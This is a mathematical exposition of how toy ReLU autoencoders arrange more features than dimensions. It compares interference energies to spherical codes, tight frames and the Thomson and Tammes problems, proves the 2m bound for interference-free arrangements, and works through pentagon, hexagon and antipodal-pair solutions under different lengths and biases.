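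The ReLU force between two points is zero when they are at least 90 degrees apart. For three points on a circle, an equilateral triangle has a Coulomb energy of 1.73, and an antipodal pair with the third point midway between them has 1.91, so electrons would settle into the triangle. Both arrangements have zero ReLU energy. In general, the ReLU energy is zero exactly when no two directions have a positive inner product, which makes them a spherical code with t = 0. Whether N features can avoid first-order interference altogether therefore depends on whether such a code with N points exists.

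In terms of the squared distance r = 2 − 2t, the ReLU potential is

f(r) = max(0, 1 − r/2)².

The slope of f is −(1 − r/2) up to r = 2 and zero afterwards, so f never increases and is convex. But f isn't completely monotonic, because it is flat beyond r = 2. As Cohn and Kumar point out, completely monotonic functions are analytic, and an analytic function that vanishes on an interval vanishes everywhere. The theorem that sharp arrangements are best under every completely monotonic potential therefore doesn't apply directly to f. Approximating f by completely monotonic functions isn't possible either, because a limit of such functions is again completely monotonic.

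The short proof for the regular simplex carries over because it requires only a decreasing, convex potential. But it gives only the trivial lower bound "energy ≥ 0", since all angles in a simplex are above 90 degrees, where f and its slope are both zero. The proof's uniqueness claim does not carry over, because it requires strict convexity and f is not strictly convex.

### The linear autoencoder and the frame potential

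The shape of the potential depends on the activation function. If the output applies a function φ instead of the ReLU, an active feature with value x produces a reading of φ(tx) in a feature whose direction has inner product t with its own. The pair potential is the average of φ(tx)² over x. The ReLU cuts the potential off at 90 degrees, and squaring the error makes it a parabola below that angle.

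With a linear output, φ(z) = z, the potential is t² (up to the factor 1/3), and opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones. Here we don't even need sparse data. The best bias cancels the average error, and the features are independent with the same variance σ² = p/3 − p²/4, so at every density the loss is exactly

σ² [ Σᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² ].

Elhage and colleagues derive the same bracketed expression by adapting earlier work on linear networks. Since p appears only in σ², making the data sparser rescales the loss but doesn't change the best weights.

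This also shows why superposition can't help a linear autoencoder. The bracket is the squared distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix. In terms of the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, it equals n minus the sum of 2λ − λ². At most m eigenvalues are nonzero, and each adds at most 1 to the sum, so the bracket is at least n − m. A network reaches this bound by keeping m features in perpendicular directions and dropping the rest. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) uses this argument for its linear baseline.

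In signal processing, the sum of all the squared inner products between unit directions, including each direction's product with itself, is called the frame potential. *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem* (Mixon, Needham and colleagues, 2021) gives its minimum as N²/m for N directions in m dimensions, with N at least m. As before, the eigenvalues add up to N and at most m of them are nonzero, so the sum of their squares is smallest when all m are equal to N/m. Arrangements that reach this minimum are called unit-norm tight frames. They satisfy WWᵀ = (N/m)I, which means the directions are equally spread along every axis. Without the N products of directions with themselves, the minimum is N(N − m)/m.

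The frame potential is also unusually easy to minimise, because every local minimum is a global one, as Benedetto and Fickus proved in 2003. Mixon and colleagues, who prove the theorem for complex vectors, contrast this with the Thomson and Tammes problems, which appear to have exponentially many local minima that aren't global. Ambrus (2014) proves it for the real sphere, the case that matters here, in *A short proof for the characterisation of tight frames*. The result doesn't transfer directly to the ReLU energy. The frame potential is a function of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ alone, but the ReLU energy isn't, because it depends on the signs of individual inner products.

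### The pentagon under three activation functions

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's own model has a power function at the output, φ(z) = zᵏ with k odd, no bias, and feature values that are symmetric around zero. Expanding the loss in p as above gives a first-order term with pair potential t²ᵏ. With a high power, small overlaps add almost nothing to the loss. At 72 degrees, for instance, t² is 0.095 but t⁶ is less than 0.001. Opposite directions still add as much to the loss as identical ones, and making the inner product negative doesn't help, because an active feature can be negative as well as positive. For k of at least 3, the network can gain from superposition, up to a limit of order mᵏ features instead of m. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner list a precise understanding of this first-order energy among their open problems.

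A regular pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows how much the choice matters. Five pairs of directions are 72 degrees apart and five are 144 degrees apart, which gives ten ordered pairs of each kind.

| Output | Pair potential | At 72° | At 144° | Energy of the pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | t² | 0.095 | 0.655 | 7.5 |
| Cubic | t⁶ | 0.001 | 0.280 | 2.81 |
| ReLU | max(0, t)² | 0.095 | 0 | 0.955 |

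In the linear case, the pentagon is a tight frame and reaches the minimum loss for five unit directions, N(N − m)/m = 7.5, as Shi and colleagues also note. But keeping two perpendicular features and dropping the other three gives a loss of only 3. A linear network could match this with the pentagon by shortening every direction to a squared length of 0.4. Shi and colleagues find that 3 is also the lowest loss that a linear decoder with its own weights can reach for five features in two dimensions.

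With the ReLU, the 87 per cent of the linear energy that came from the pairs at 144 degrees disappears. The pentagon's loss falls to 0.955, well below the 3 for two perpendicular features. It is also slightly below the loss of 1 for the closest competitor, a square of two antipodal pairs that drops the fifth feature and has no interference. This margin is small enough that the assumptions about length and bias could matter a great deal.

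The linear and ReLU energies differ only in whether the sign of each inner product matters. If we reverse one of the pentagon's five directions, every squared inner product t² stays the same, and so the linear energy is still 7.5. But the reversed direction is 36 degrees from two of the others, so the ReLU energy rises from 0.955 to 3.19.

The feature dimensionality Dᵢ doesn't depend on the signs of the dot products either, and for unit directions the frame potential is the sum of 1/Dᵢ over the represented features. Each of the pentagon's five features has a dimensionality of 2/5, so the sum is 12.5, and subtracting 1 for each direction's dot product with itself gives 7.5 again. Dimensionality thus measures the interference in a linear decoder's output.

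### A quadratic model with larger blocks

The potential t² doesn't rule out superposition in every model. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied a network that isn't an autoencoder. Its target is a single number, the weighted sum of squares Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network computes the m hidden numbers Wx, squares each of them, and adds them up with a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected loss is

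(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where κ is the average of xᵢ⁴, known as the kurtosis. It is large for a variable that is usually zero and occasionally far from it.

Squaring the hidden numbers produces products xᵢxⱼ that the target doesn't contain, and these create the interference term. Its pair potential is t², as in the linear autoencoder, but its weight relative to the feature benefit now depends on the data. At κ = 3, the value for a normal distribution, both sums have weight 2, and for equal importances of 1 the loss is twice the bracket in the linear autoencoder's loss. Superposition and dropping features then give the same loss. Superposition does worse when κ is below 3, but above 3 errors in the feature benefit count for more than interference, and sharing dimensions can lower the loss. For sparse features whose active values are uniform on an interval around zero,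 Scherlis and colleagues find κ = 9/(5p), so the threshold is p = 0.6.

Sparse data therefore favour superposition in both models, but for different reasons. In the quadratic model, sparsity increases the weight of the feature benefit without changing the form of the interference. In the autoencoder, the ReLU removes part of the interference, and inputs where it fails to do so are less common when the data are sparse.

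Scherlis and colleagues prove that when a network uses its full capacity, meaning the feature dimensionalities add up to m, the directions split into orthogonal blocks, each a tight frame up to the lengths of its vectors. There can be many small blocks or a single large one. In their quadratic model, the features that share dimensions all belong to one large block, whereas the ReLU autoencoder tends to form many small ones.

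Whether features split into blocks depends partly on the pair potential, as four directions in the plane show. A square consists of two antipodal pairs at right angles, so it has two blocks. A fan with directions at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees can't be split into blocks. Both are tight frames with an energy of 4 under t², so a quadratic model with equal importances doesn't favor the square. For larger numbers of features, most tight frames have no small blocks. The ReLU potential does favor the square, which has an energy of 0, compared with 3 for the fan.

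Scherlis and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on lengths. Within a block, a feature's squared length must be proportional to its capacity, but separate blocks can be scaled independently. The quadratic loss leads to proportional lengths anyway, so small blocks have no advantage under that loss, but the autoencoder may need the freedom to scale blocks separately. This could well matter when features differ in importance. For identical features of equal length, the sign of the inner products can explain the preference for small blocks, but the explanation based on lengths can't.

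In their experiments, they trained both types of network on six features in three dimensions, varying the sparsity and the importance of one feature. In the autoencoder, that feature's capacity stays close to 1/2 over a wide range of settings, as expected if it belongs to an antipodal pair. In the quadratic model, its capacity changes smoothly between 0 and 1 once the data are sparse enough. This difference matters for interpreting the network, because with small blocks one can rotate the hidden layer so that each coordinate mixes only a few features, or only two for antipodal pairs. In one large block, each coordinate mixes many features under any rotation.

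## Up to twice as many features as dimensions: arrangements without interference

A set of feature directions has zero ReLU energy when every two of them are at least 90 degrees apart. The network then makes no error on inputs with a single active feature. In m dimensions, 2m features can be arranged this way, with an antipodal pair on each of m perpendicular axes, but 2m + 1 features cannot.

This limit holds even if training is free to choose the lengths and biases. Suppose the network reads every feature correctly whenever that feature alone is active. Then ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²x + bᵢ) equals x for every x between 0 and 1, which requires ‖Wᵢ‖ = 1 and bᵢ = 0. With zero bias, the other features stay at zero only if their inner products with Wᵢ are zero or negative. (If active features always had the value 1, it would be enough that ‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ = 1, and longer directions with negative biases could tolerate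 some acute angles.)

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a sparse autoencoder whose units match the true feature directions has zero loss, to leading order in the density, if the same condition holds, namely that no two directions have a positive inner product.

### Why 2m is the limit

The bound has a short proof by induction on the dimension. Take a set of unit directions with no positive inner products, pick one of them, v, and subtract from every other direction its component along v. For two of the remainders, the inner product is

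uᵢ · uⱼ − (uᵢ · v)(uⱼ · v).

The first term is zero or negative. Both factors in the second are zero or negative, so their product is at least zero, and subtracting it can't make the result positive. The remainders therefore have no positive inner products either, and they lie in a space of m − 1 dimensions. A remainder is zero only if the original direction was −v, which can occur only once. Going down one dimension therefore removes at most two directions, v and −v. Only two directions fit on a line, so at most 2m fit in m dimensions.

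In *The Closest Packing of Spherical Caps in n Dimensions* (1955), Rankin gave essentially this argument for circular caps on a sphere. Caps with an angular radius of 45 degrees don't overlap if their centres are at least 90 degrees apart, and Rankin showed that the most that fit is 2m. If the caps are any larger, at most m + 1 fit, so wherever there is room for m + 2 caps there is room for 2m.

Van der Waerden and Schütte (1951), in *Auf welcher Kugel haben 5, 6, 7, 8 oder 9 Punkte*, had already shown that five points on a sphere in three dimensions can be spread no farther apart than six. Davenport and Hajós posed the result for m + 2 points in m dimensions as a problem in a Hungarian journal the same year. Kuperberg, in *An extremum property characterizing the n-dimensional regular cross-polytope*, extended both results to points anywhere inside the ball. It follows that the smallest spherical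 container for five balls of radius 1 has radius 1 + √2, and that it also holds a sixth.

### Why the directions split into blocks

Arrangements without interference also divide into orthogonal blocks. We can call two directions linked if their inner product is negative; otherwise they are perpendicular. Each block consists of directions connected by chains of links, so directions in different blocks are perpendicular. A block of k directions spans either k or k − 1 dimensions.

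To see this, suppose the directions in a block are linearly dependent, so that Σ cᵢuᵢ = 0 with at least one cᵢ different from zero. Move the terms with negative coefficients to the other side. Both sides are now the same vector z, and each is a sum of directions with positive weights. The squared length of z is the inner product of the two sides. It is a sum of positive weights times inner products that are zero or negative, so z must be zero. Each side therefore vanishes by itself, and we can replace every coefficient by its absolute value:

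Σ |cᵢ| uᵢ = 0.

None of these coefficients can be zero. If the coefficient of uₖ were zero, every term in the inner product of the sum with uₖ would be zero or negative. These terms add up to zero, so each would be zero, and uₖ would be perpendicular to every direction with a nonzero coefficient. The same would hold for any other direction with a zero coefficient, so the block would split into two perpendicular sets, which a block cannot do. A block also has only one dependency, up to scaling, because two different ones could be combined to make a coefficient zero.

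Each block thus has either as many directions as dimensions or one more. If the N directions span all m dimensions, exactly N − m blocks have one more direction than dimensions. Each of these blocks needs at least one dimension of its own, so N − m is at most m, which again proves the bound of 2m. When N = 2m, there are m such blocks in m dimensions, so each is one-dimensional and contains two opposite directions. The only possible arrangement is therefore m antipodal pairs.

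*On Theorems of Šiňajová, Rankin and Kuperberg Concerning Spherical Point Configurations* (Alfakih, 2019) gives a matrix version of this proof. For unit directions without acute angles, the Gram matrix is I − Δ, where Δ has no negative entries. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the largest eigenvalue of each connected block of Δ occurs only once in that block, and the rank of the Gram matrix drops by one for each block where this eigenvalue equals 1. Kuperberg's version of the splitting theorem, which Alfakih also proves, divides the whole space among N − m blocks by attaching any leftover directions to one of the blocks with an extra direction. In Alfakih's example of five points in three dimensions, two antipodal pairs lie on the x-axis and the y-axis, and the single point on the z-axis can join either pair.

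For N between m + 2 and 2m there are at least two blocks, so some angle is 90 degrees and the smallest angle can't exceed 90 degrees. The arrangements without interference are therefore exactly the solutions of the Tammes problem. This doesn't hold for N ≤ m + 1, because the regular simplex is then the only Tammes solution, while many less regular arrangements also have zero ReLU energy.

### Blocks in the network

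Elhage and colleagues noticed orthogonal blocks in their trained networks and described them as tegum products, which are polytopes built by placing smaller ones in perpendicular subspaces. The triangular bipyramid is one example. If its five features shared the three dimensions equally, each would have a dimensionality of 3/5. Instead, the trained networks had some features at 2/3, the value for a triangle, and others at 1/2. The researchers suggested that training may favor separate blocks because interference among many features at once could greatly increase the loss.

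For up to 2m features, linear algebra is enough to explain the blocks, because a network that avoids first-order interference among m + 2 or more features can't place them all in a single block. If a block of d + 1 directions is a regular simplex, each feature's dimensionality is d/(d + 1), which gives 1/2 for pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues found clusters at all three values. They also found pentagons and square antiprisms, which this argument doesn't cover because neighbouring directions in them form acute angles.

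Because of the dependency Σ |cᵢ|uᵢ = 0, the hidden layer is zero when all the features in such a block are active with values proportional to the coefficients |cᵢ|. No decoder can then distinguish the input from an empty one. Shi and colleagues point this out for the triangle, where it happens when all three features have the same value. In an antipodal pair, it takes only two active features. Each surplus feature adds one block where this can happen, whatever the shape of the blocks.

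### Five features in three dimensions

With N = 5 and m = 3, two blocks each hold an extra direction. The possible arrangements are the Tammes solutions for five points, which consist of an antipodal pair and three directions in the perpendicular plane that are at least 90 degrees apart.

Gaps of 120 degrees between these three give the triangular bipyramid. Gaps of 90, 90 and 180 degrees give two antipodal pairs and a fifth direction perpendicular to both. This is the square pyramid with its base on a great circle. The ReLU energy is zero for both arrangements and for every arrangement in between.

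Repulsive forces break this tie, but the result depends on the force. Under Coulomb's law, the bipyramid has the lowest energy. As the exponent grows without bound, the lowest-energy arrangement instead approaches the one with two antipodal pairs, as Bondarenko, Hardin and Saff proved in *Mesh ratios for best-packing and limits of minimal energy configurations* (2012). Under the logarithmic energy, the best arrangement without acute angles consists of N − m perpendicular regular simplices, according to *Log-optimal (d+2)-configurations in d-dimensions* (2019). For five points in three dimensions, this is the bipyramid.

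### Inputs with two active features

The arrangements have equal ReLU energy, so which one the network learns depends on inputs with more than one active feature. The bipyramid's fourth and fifth directions form a separate block, so it is enough to compare two ways of placing the other three features in a plane: an equilateral triangle, or an antipodal pair with the third direction perpendicular to it.

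Elhage and colleagues computed exact losses for several ways of storing three features in two dimensions, but not for the triangle. Elsewhere they consider it unsurprising that an equilateral triangle is the best strategy for three equally important and equally sparse features. Calculating the triangle's loss shows that another strategy is better for the kind of data they used.

Suppose features i and j are active with values x and y, and their inner product is −a, where a lies between 0 and 1. The network reads feature i as ReLU(x − ay), which is too low by min(x, ay). It reads feature j too low by min(y, ax). An inactive feature k receives x(uᵢ · uₖ) + y(uⱼ · uₖ), which is zero or negative, so the ReLU correctly returns zero. The loss on inputs with two active features is therefore a sum over pairs after all, as long as no directions form an acute angle:

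L = 2p² Σ_{i<j} g(|uᵢ · uⱼ|) + terms of order p³, where g(a) is the average of min(x, ay)².

If active features always equal 1, then g(a) = a². If their values are uniform between 0 and 1, we can fix y first and write c = ay. The average over x is

∫₀ᶜ x² dx + c²(1 − c) = c² − (2/3)c³.

Since y² averages 1/3 and y³ averages 1/4, averaging over y gives

g(a) = a²/3 − a³/6.

The triangle has three pairs with a = 1/2. The other arrangement has one pair with a = 1 and two perpendicular pairs, which add nothing. The table also includes exponentially distributed values with mean 1, for which g(a) = 2a²/(1 + a)².

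| Values of active features | g(1/2) | g(1) | Triangle: 3g(1/2) | Antipodal pair and perpendicular direction: g(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| uniform on [0, 1] | 0.0625 | 0.1667 | 0.1875 | 0.1667 |
| exponential, mean 1 | 0.2222 | 0.5 | 0.6667 | 0.5 |

The triangle has the lower loss if active features always equal 1, and the antipodal arrangement has the lower loss in the other two cases. The result depends on how much worse a full overlap is than a half overlap. With constant values, a full overlap produces four times the squared error of a half overlap, so three half overlaps are better than one full overlap. With uniform values, it produces only 8/3 times as much, because the error in a feature's reading can't exceed the feature's value, and the smaller of two varying values is often close to zero. If values are uniform between a minimum c and 1, the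 triangle has the lower loss once c exceeds about 0.43.

Neither the Coulomb energy nor the ReLU energy depends on this difference. At first order, the distribution of values only rescales the loss, but at second order it changes the shape of the pair potential and the direction of the force. Since g grows with a, the force pulls two directions that are more than 90 degrees apart back towards a right angle, whereas electrons that far apart still repel each other.

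For three features, the comparison at zero bias doesn't need the approximation. When all three features of a triangle are active with uniform values, each reading is too low by the smaller of the feature's own value and the average of the other two, and the expected loss is 1/2. Adding up the cases gives an exact loss of

3p²/8 + p³/8

for the triangle and p²/3 for the antipodal arrangement, which is therefore better at every density. If active features always equal 1, the losses are 3p²/2 + 3p³/2 and 2p², so the triangle's advantage ends at p = 1/3.

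Training can also adjust lengths and biases, but for sparse data with uniform values this doesn't change the ranking of arrangements. A small change δ in a length or bias raises the loss by order pδ² on inputs with one active feature and lowers it by at most order p²δ on inputs with two. The best δ is therefore of order p, and the resulting reduction in loss is of order p³.

With uniform values at low density, the triangle's loss is only about 12.5 per cent higher than the other arrangement's. To this order, the equilateral triangle is also an extremely shallow local minimum. If two of its directions move apart symmetrically until they are opposite, the sum over pairs rises from 0.1875 to about 0.18754 before it falls to 0.1667. Gradient descent could easily spend a long time near the triangle, since the forces are of order p² and almost cancel.

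### Larger blocks

The same calculation applies to larger simplices. A regular simplex of d + 1 features in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 pairs with a = 1/d, so its sum over pairs is

(d + 1)/(2d) if active features always equal 1, and 1/6 + (d − 1)/(12d²) if their values are uniform.

With constant values, the sum falls as the block grows, and the best arrangement divides the dimensions evenly among the blocks. With uniform values, the sum is 1/6 for an antipodal pair and higher for every larger simplex. An arrangement without interference that spans the space has N − m blocks with an extra direction. For uniform values, the best such arrangement built from regular simplices therefore has N − m antipodal pairs and gives each of the remaining 2m − N features its own dimension.

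Six features in four dimensions show both effects. For two triangles, the sum is 1.5 with constant values and 0.375 with uniform ones. For a pair and a tetrahedron it is 1.667 and 0.352, and for two pairs and two dedicated dimensions it is 2 and 0.333. Switching from constant to uniform values therefore reverses the order of the three arrangements.

For five features in three dimensions, the different criteria compare as follows:

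| Criterion | Triangular bipyramid | Two antipodal pairs and a perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest angle | 90° | 90° |
| ReLU energy | 0 | 0 |
| Coulomb energy | 6.475 | 6.657 |
| Loss, values always 1 | 3.5p² | 4p² |
| Loss, values uniform on [0, 1] | 0.708p² | 0.667p² |

The losses are calculated to leading order in p. A network trained on constant values should therefore reach the same arrangement as five electrons. For uniformly distributed values, however, the arrangement with the lowest loss minimizes the repulsion energy only in the limit of very high exponents.

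### Why antipodal pairs are so common

When a network has many more features than dimensions, the tie-break hardly matters. To first order in p, each additional represented feature lowers the loss by p/3 and adds no interference until N reaches 2m. A sufficiently sparse network therefore reaches a lower loss by representing at least 2m features than by representing fewer. If it represents exactly 2m, with no acute angles between them, the features must form antipodal pairs, whatever the distribution of their values. This fits the plateau at half a dimension per feature that Elhage and colleagues saw over a wide range of densities.

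The distribution of feature values matters when the data contain fewer than 2m features, because the network can then represent all of them in more than one arrangement. If the values are uniformly distributed, antipodal pairs have the lowest loss among the regular arrangements in this case too. The triangles and tetrahedra that Elhage and colleagues found in networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions don't follow from either argument. They may be local minima, or they may depend on densities too high for an expansion in p to hold.

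*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports nearly exact antipodal pairs in a trained toy network, with cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999. A sparse autoencoder used to recover the features learned a single unit for the axis that two paired features share. The unit's direction matched both features almost perfectly, but it fired only for the one on the positive side, and removing it had no effect on the other. In two sparse autoencoders of different quality, five antipodal pairs accounted for every feature that had a matching unit but didn't respond to its removal. The better autoencoder had the same problem because learning the shared axis more accurately makes the false match more convincing.

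## More than twice as many features as dimensions

When a network represents more than 2m features, at least two of their directions form an acute angle, so the ReLU energy is above zero in every arrangement. In two dimensions this starts with the fifth feature. Charges on a circle also get crowded, but they must stay on the circle at separate positions. Unlike the charges, a network can change the lengths of its feature vectors, give several features the same direction, and adjust biases, and each of these options changes which arrangement is best.

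To keep the numbers simple, multiply the first-order loss by 3, so that leaving out a feature costs 1. With unit lengths and zero bias, the cost is

H = n − N + Σ_{i≠j} max(0, uᵢ · uⱼ)².

### Leaving features out

The ReLU energy of a regular polygon is 0 for the square, 0.955 for the pentagon, 3 for the hexagon, 5.44 for the heptagon and 8 for the octagon. With six features, the total is 3 for the hexagon, 2 for a square with two features left out, and 1.955 for a pentagon with one left out, because each omitted feature adds 1. Charges cannot be left out, so six of them on a circle always form a regular hexagon.

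For unit lengths and zero bias, the pentagon is the best arrangement in the plane for any number of features from five upwards. Consider first an arrangement of N directions, with N at least six. If removing one direction lowers the energy by 1 or more, we can leave that feature out without raising the loss. If there is no such direction, the squared positive overlaps of each direction add up to less than 1/2, since the energy counts each pair twice. The total energy is then below N/2, and every gap between neighbours is more than 45 degrees, so N is at most seven. The contribution of a gap, cos² up to 90 degrees and zero beyond, is convex above 45 degrees, so equal gaps give the lowest total for neighbouring pairs. That total is 3 for six directions and 5.44 for seven, neither of which is below N/2. This contradiction means we can always remove directions until five are left. For five, a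 gap of 45 degrees or less would add at least 1 by itself. Otherwise, equal gaps are again best by convexity, and they give 0.955.

The pentagon's advantage over the square is only 0.045, so small changes to the data can reverse it. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two hidden dimensions on five features of unequal importance. At a density of 0.2, it represented the four most important features as two antipodal pairs and left out the fifth. At a density of 0.1, it represented all five as a pentagon.

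In higher dimensions, too, unit lengths and zero bias favour leaving features out. Take N directions that come in antipodal pairs and form a tight frame. For every inner product t there is another equal to −t, so the ReLU removes exactly half of the frame potential N²/m. Subtracting the N products of directions with themselves leaves an energy of N²/(2m) − N and a cost of

n − 2N + N²/(2m),

which is lowest at N = 2m. For twelve features in three dimensions, the icosahedron costs 12, while an octahedron with six features left out costs 6.

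Trained networks also leave out some features from an identical set when many are active at once. Guo and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with about 50 active on a typical input. When the hidden layer was narrow, the features split into a group with lengths of order one and a group with lengths near zero. As the researchers widened the layer, the first group grew continuously until it included every feature, and it always contained more features than the layer had dimensions.

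### Features that share a direction

Two features can occupy the same point, whereas two charges cannot. If the network has to represent every feature at unit length, it is sometimes better for features to share directions than to spread out evenly.

If we add a fifth direction to a square, at an angle φ from one corner and 90° − φ from the next, it adds 2(cos²φ + sin²φ) = 2 to the energy, whatever φ is. Sharing a corner's direction therefore adds no more energy than pointing halfway between two corners.

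Ten features in two dimensions have lower ReLU energy when pairs of them share a direction than when all ten are evenly spaced. A regular decagon has an energy of 15, and a pentagon with two features at each corner has an energy of 13.82. The energies in the table include each pair twice, once in each order.

| Pairs | Decagon | Pentagon with two features per corner |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 20 at 36°: 13.09 | 10 at 0° and 10 at 72°: 10.95 |
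| Second neighbours | 20 at 72°: 1.91 | 20 at 72°: 1.91 |
| Third neighbours | 20 at 108°: 0 | 10 at 72° and 10 at 144°: 0.95 |
| Total | 15.00 | 13.82 |

The difference comes from the gaps between nearest neighbours. Below 45 degrees, cos² is concave, so two equal gaps can have a higher energy than one small and one large gap with the same sum. Two gaps of 36 degrees have an average cos² of 0.65, and gaps of 0 and 72 degrees have an average of 0.55. Pairing up also brings some third neighbours within 90 degrees of each other, but this adds less energy than the nearest-neighbour terms lose. For repelling charges, the corresponding function is convex at every distance, so equal gaps always give the lowest energy.

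The decagon isn't even a local minimum. If every second gap shrinks while the others widen by the same amount, the energy falls immediately and keeps falling until the points meet in pairs. The paired pentagon, by contrast, is stable. If the two features at one corner move apart, each by a small angle δ (in radians), the repulsion between them contributes about 8δ² less energy, but the repulsion from features at the neighbouring corners contributes about 12.9δ² more.

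These results assume that every feature has length one. A network that can leave features out would do much better by dropping five of the ten, which costs 5.955 in total. And if the network can also shorten directions, sharing and leaving out turn out to be equally good. Suppose two features have the same direction and lengths a and c. At zero bias, their own reconstruction errors and their interference with each other add up to

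(1 − a²)² + (1 − c²)² + 2a²c² = 1 + (1 − a² − c²)².

This equals 1 whenever a² + c² = 1. The pair's interference with all other features also depends only on a² + c², so it equals that of a single unit direction. The network can therefore move gradually from representing one of the two features fully (a = 1, c = 0) to representing both at length 1/√2 without changing the first-order loss. The same-sign solution that Tom McGrath found for two features in one dimension is the case where both have length 1/√2.

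### Negative biases and longer directions

So far the bias has been zero. A negative bias removes the interference from small overlaps but also lowers the readings of active features. The network can offset this reduction by making those features' vectors longer.

The exact loss that Chen and colleagues computed for one active feature, with a value uniform between 0 and 1, covers any lengths and biases. Write λᵢ for the squared length ‖Wᵢ‖². When no bias is positive,

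H = Σᵢ Rᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bᵢ)³ / (Wᵢ · Wⱼ),

where the second sum runs over ordered pairs i ≠ j with Wᵢ · Wⱼ > −bᵢ. The first sum is the error in reading the active feature itself:

Rᵢ = (1 − λᵢ)² − 3(1 − λᵢ)bᵢ + 3bᵢ² + bᵢ³/λᵢ² + bᵢ³/λᵢ if λᵢ > −bᵢ, and Rᵢ = 1 otherwise.

In the second case the output never responds, so the network has in effect left the feature out. (In their data exactly one feature is active on every input, so the average loss is L = H/(3n).)

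For the regular pentagon, the best squared length is 1.370 (length 1.17046) and the best bias is −0.28230. When a feature has the value x, its own output is 1.370x − 0.282, and the outputs of its two neighbours are 0.423x − 0.282. The neighbours respond only when x is above 0.67, and never by more than 0.14. At unit length and zero bias, they would respond to every positive x, by up to 0.31. The feature's own output, which would be exact at unit length and zero bias, is now zero for x below 0.21, too low from there to 0.76, and too high above that. The total error is still lower, because the interference falls from 0.955 to 0.066 while the error in the features' own outputs rises from 0 to 0.171.

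The hexagon benefits even more. Its best length is 1.32053 and its best bias −0.61814, which reduces interference from 3 to 0.225 and adds 0.643 in errors in the features' own readings. With six features, the order of the arrangements changes as the network gains more freedom:

| Arrangement of six features | Unit length, zero bias | Free length, zero bias | Free length and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
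| Square, two left out | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pentagon, one left out | 1.955 | 1.802 | 1.237 |
| Hexagon | 3 | 2 | 0.867 |

The last column corresponds to an average loss L of 0.06874 for the pentagon and 0.04819 for the hexagon, as Chen and colleagues report. Letting the lengths vary doesn't reverse the order by itself. Without a bias, the best directions are shorter than one, with squared lengths of 0.84 for the pentagon and 0.67 for the hexagon, because the only way to reduce interference is to shrink all the directions. A negative bias and longer directions together make the hexagon best.

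In sparse data, no arrangement that leaves out a feature can match the hexagon, because each omitted feature adds 1 to the loss and the hexagon's loss is only 0.867. In the data of Chen and colleagues, the network can slightly reduce the loss from an omitted feature by always guessing 1/(2n) for it, which lowers the pentagon's loss to 0.06180. This works only because their data contain no empty inputs. When most inputs are empty, as in independent sparse data, a constant guess barely reduces the loss.

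### The best number of directions in the plane

Chen and colleagues also give the best values for seven and eight directions. The last column of the table below shows how much each polygon lowers the loss compared with leaving out all its features.

| Polygon | Length | Bias | Cost H | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Pentagon | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.237 | 4.763 |
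| Hexagon | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.867 | 5.133 |
| Heptagon | 1.448 | −0.967 | 1.749 | 5.251 |
| Octagon | 1.550 | −1.291 | 2.773 | 5.227 |

Among these, the heptagon gives the largest reduction. A network with eight features therefore does slightly better with a heptagon and one feature left out (2.749) than with an octagon (2.773). The heptagon remains the best polygon in the table for any larger number of features. Free lengths and biases raise the best number of directions in the plane from five to seven, at least among these regular polygons.

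For equal lengths and biases, the closed-form loss becomes simpler and shows how the bias changes the repulsion. Let β = −b/λ, the value above which an output responds to its own feature. Then

H = n − N + N(1 − λA + λ²B),

with A = (1 − β)²(2 + β) and B = (1 − β)³ + (1/N) Σ_{i≠j} V(uᵢ · uⱼ). The pair potential is

V(t) = (t − β)³/t for t > β, and 0 otherwise.

The best squared length is λ = A/(2B), which gives H = n − NA²/(4B). So for a given β, the best arrangement still minimises an energy between points. At β = 0, the potential is the usual max(0, t)². A larger β shortens the potential's range from 90 degrees to 78 degrees at the pentagon's bias and 69 degrees at the hexagon's.

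The bias also makes even spacing more stable. At zero bias, the energy of a gap is concave below 45 degrees, which is why the decagon's points move together in pairs. With the hexagon's bias, the energy is concave only below about 33 degrees, so features spread out evenly, as charges do, over a wider range of gaps.

### Which polygons are critical points

A critical point is a setting of the weights and biases at which every derivative of the loss is zero, so gradient descent would stop if it reached that setting exactly. Chen and colleagues prove that the regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points when the other features have zero length and negative biases. Their experiments, which used at most six features, produced squares, pentagons and hexagons.

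Symmetry reduces the problem to two polynomial equations, one for the common length and one for the common bias. If the network represents all its features, the solutions with five to eight corners are isolated local minima, apart from rotations of the whole arrangement. If it leaves some features out, the loss near these polygons is flat in some directions, because an output with a sufficiently negative bias never responds and small changes to its direction or bias have no effect. A network can therefore remain at a pentagon with one feature left out even though the hexagon has a lower loss.

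They conjecture that a regular polygon with more than eight corners, and one feature per corner, is a critical point of the loss if and only if the number of corners is a multiple of four. Their plots for multiples of four up to 204 always showed a solution, and they found none for any other number from 9 to 203.

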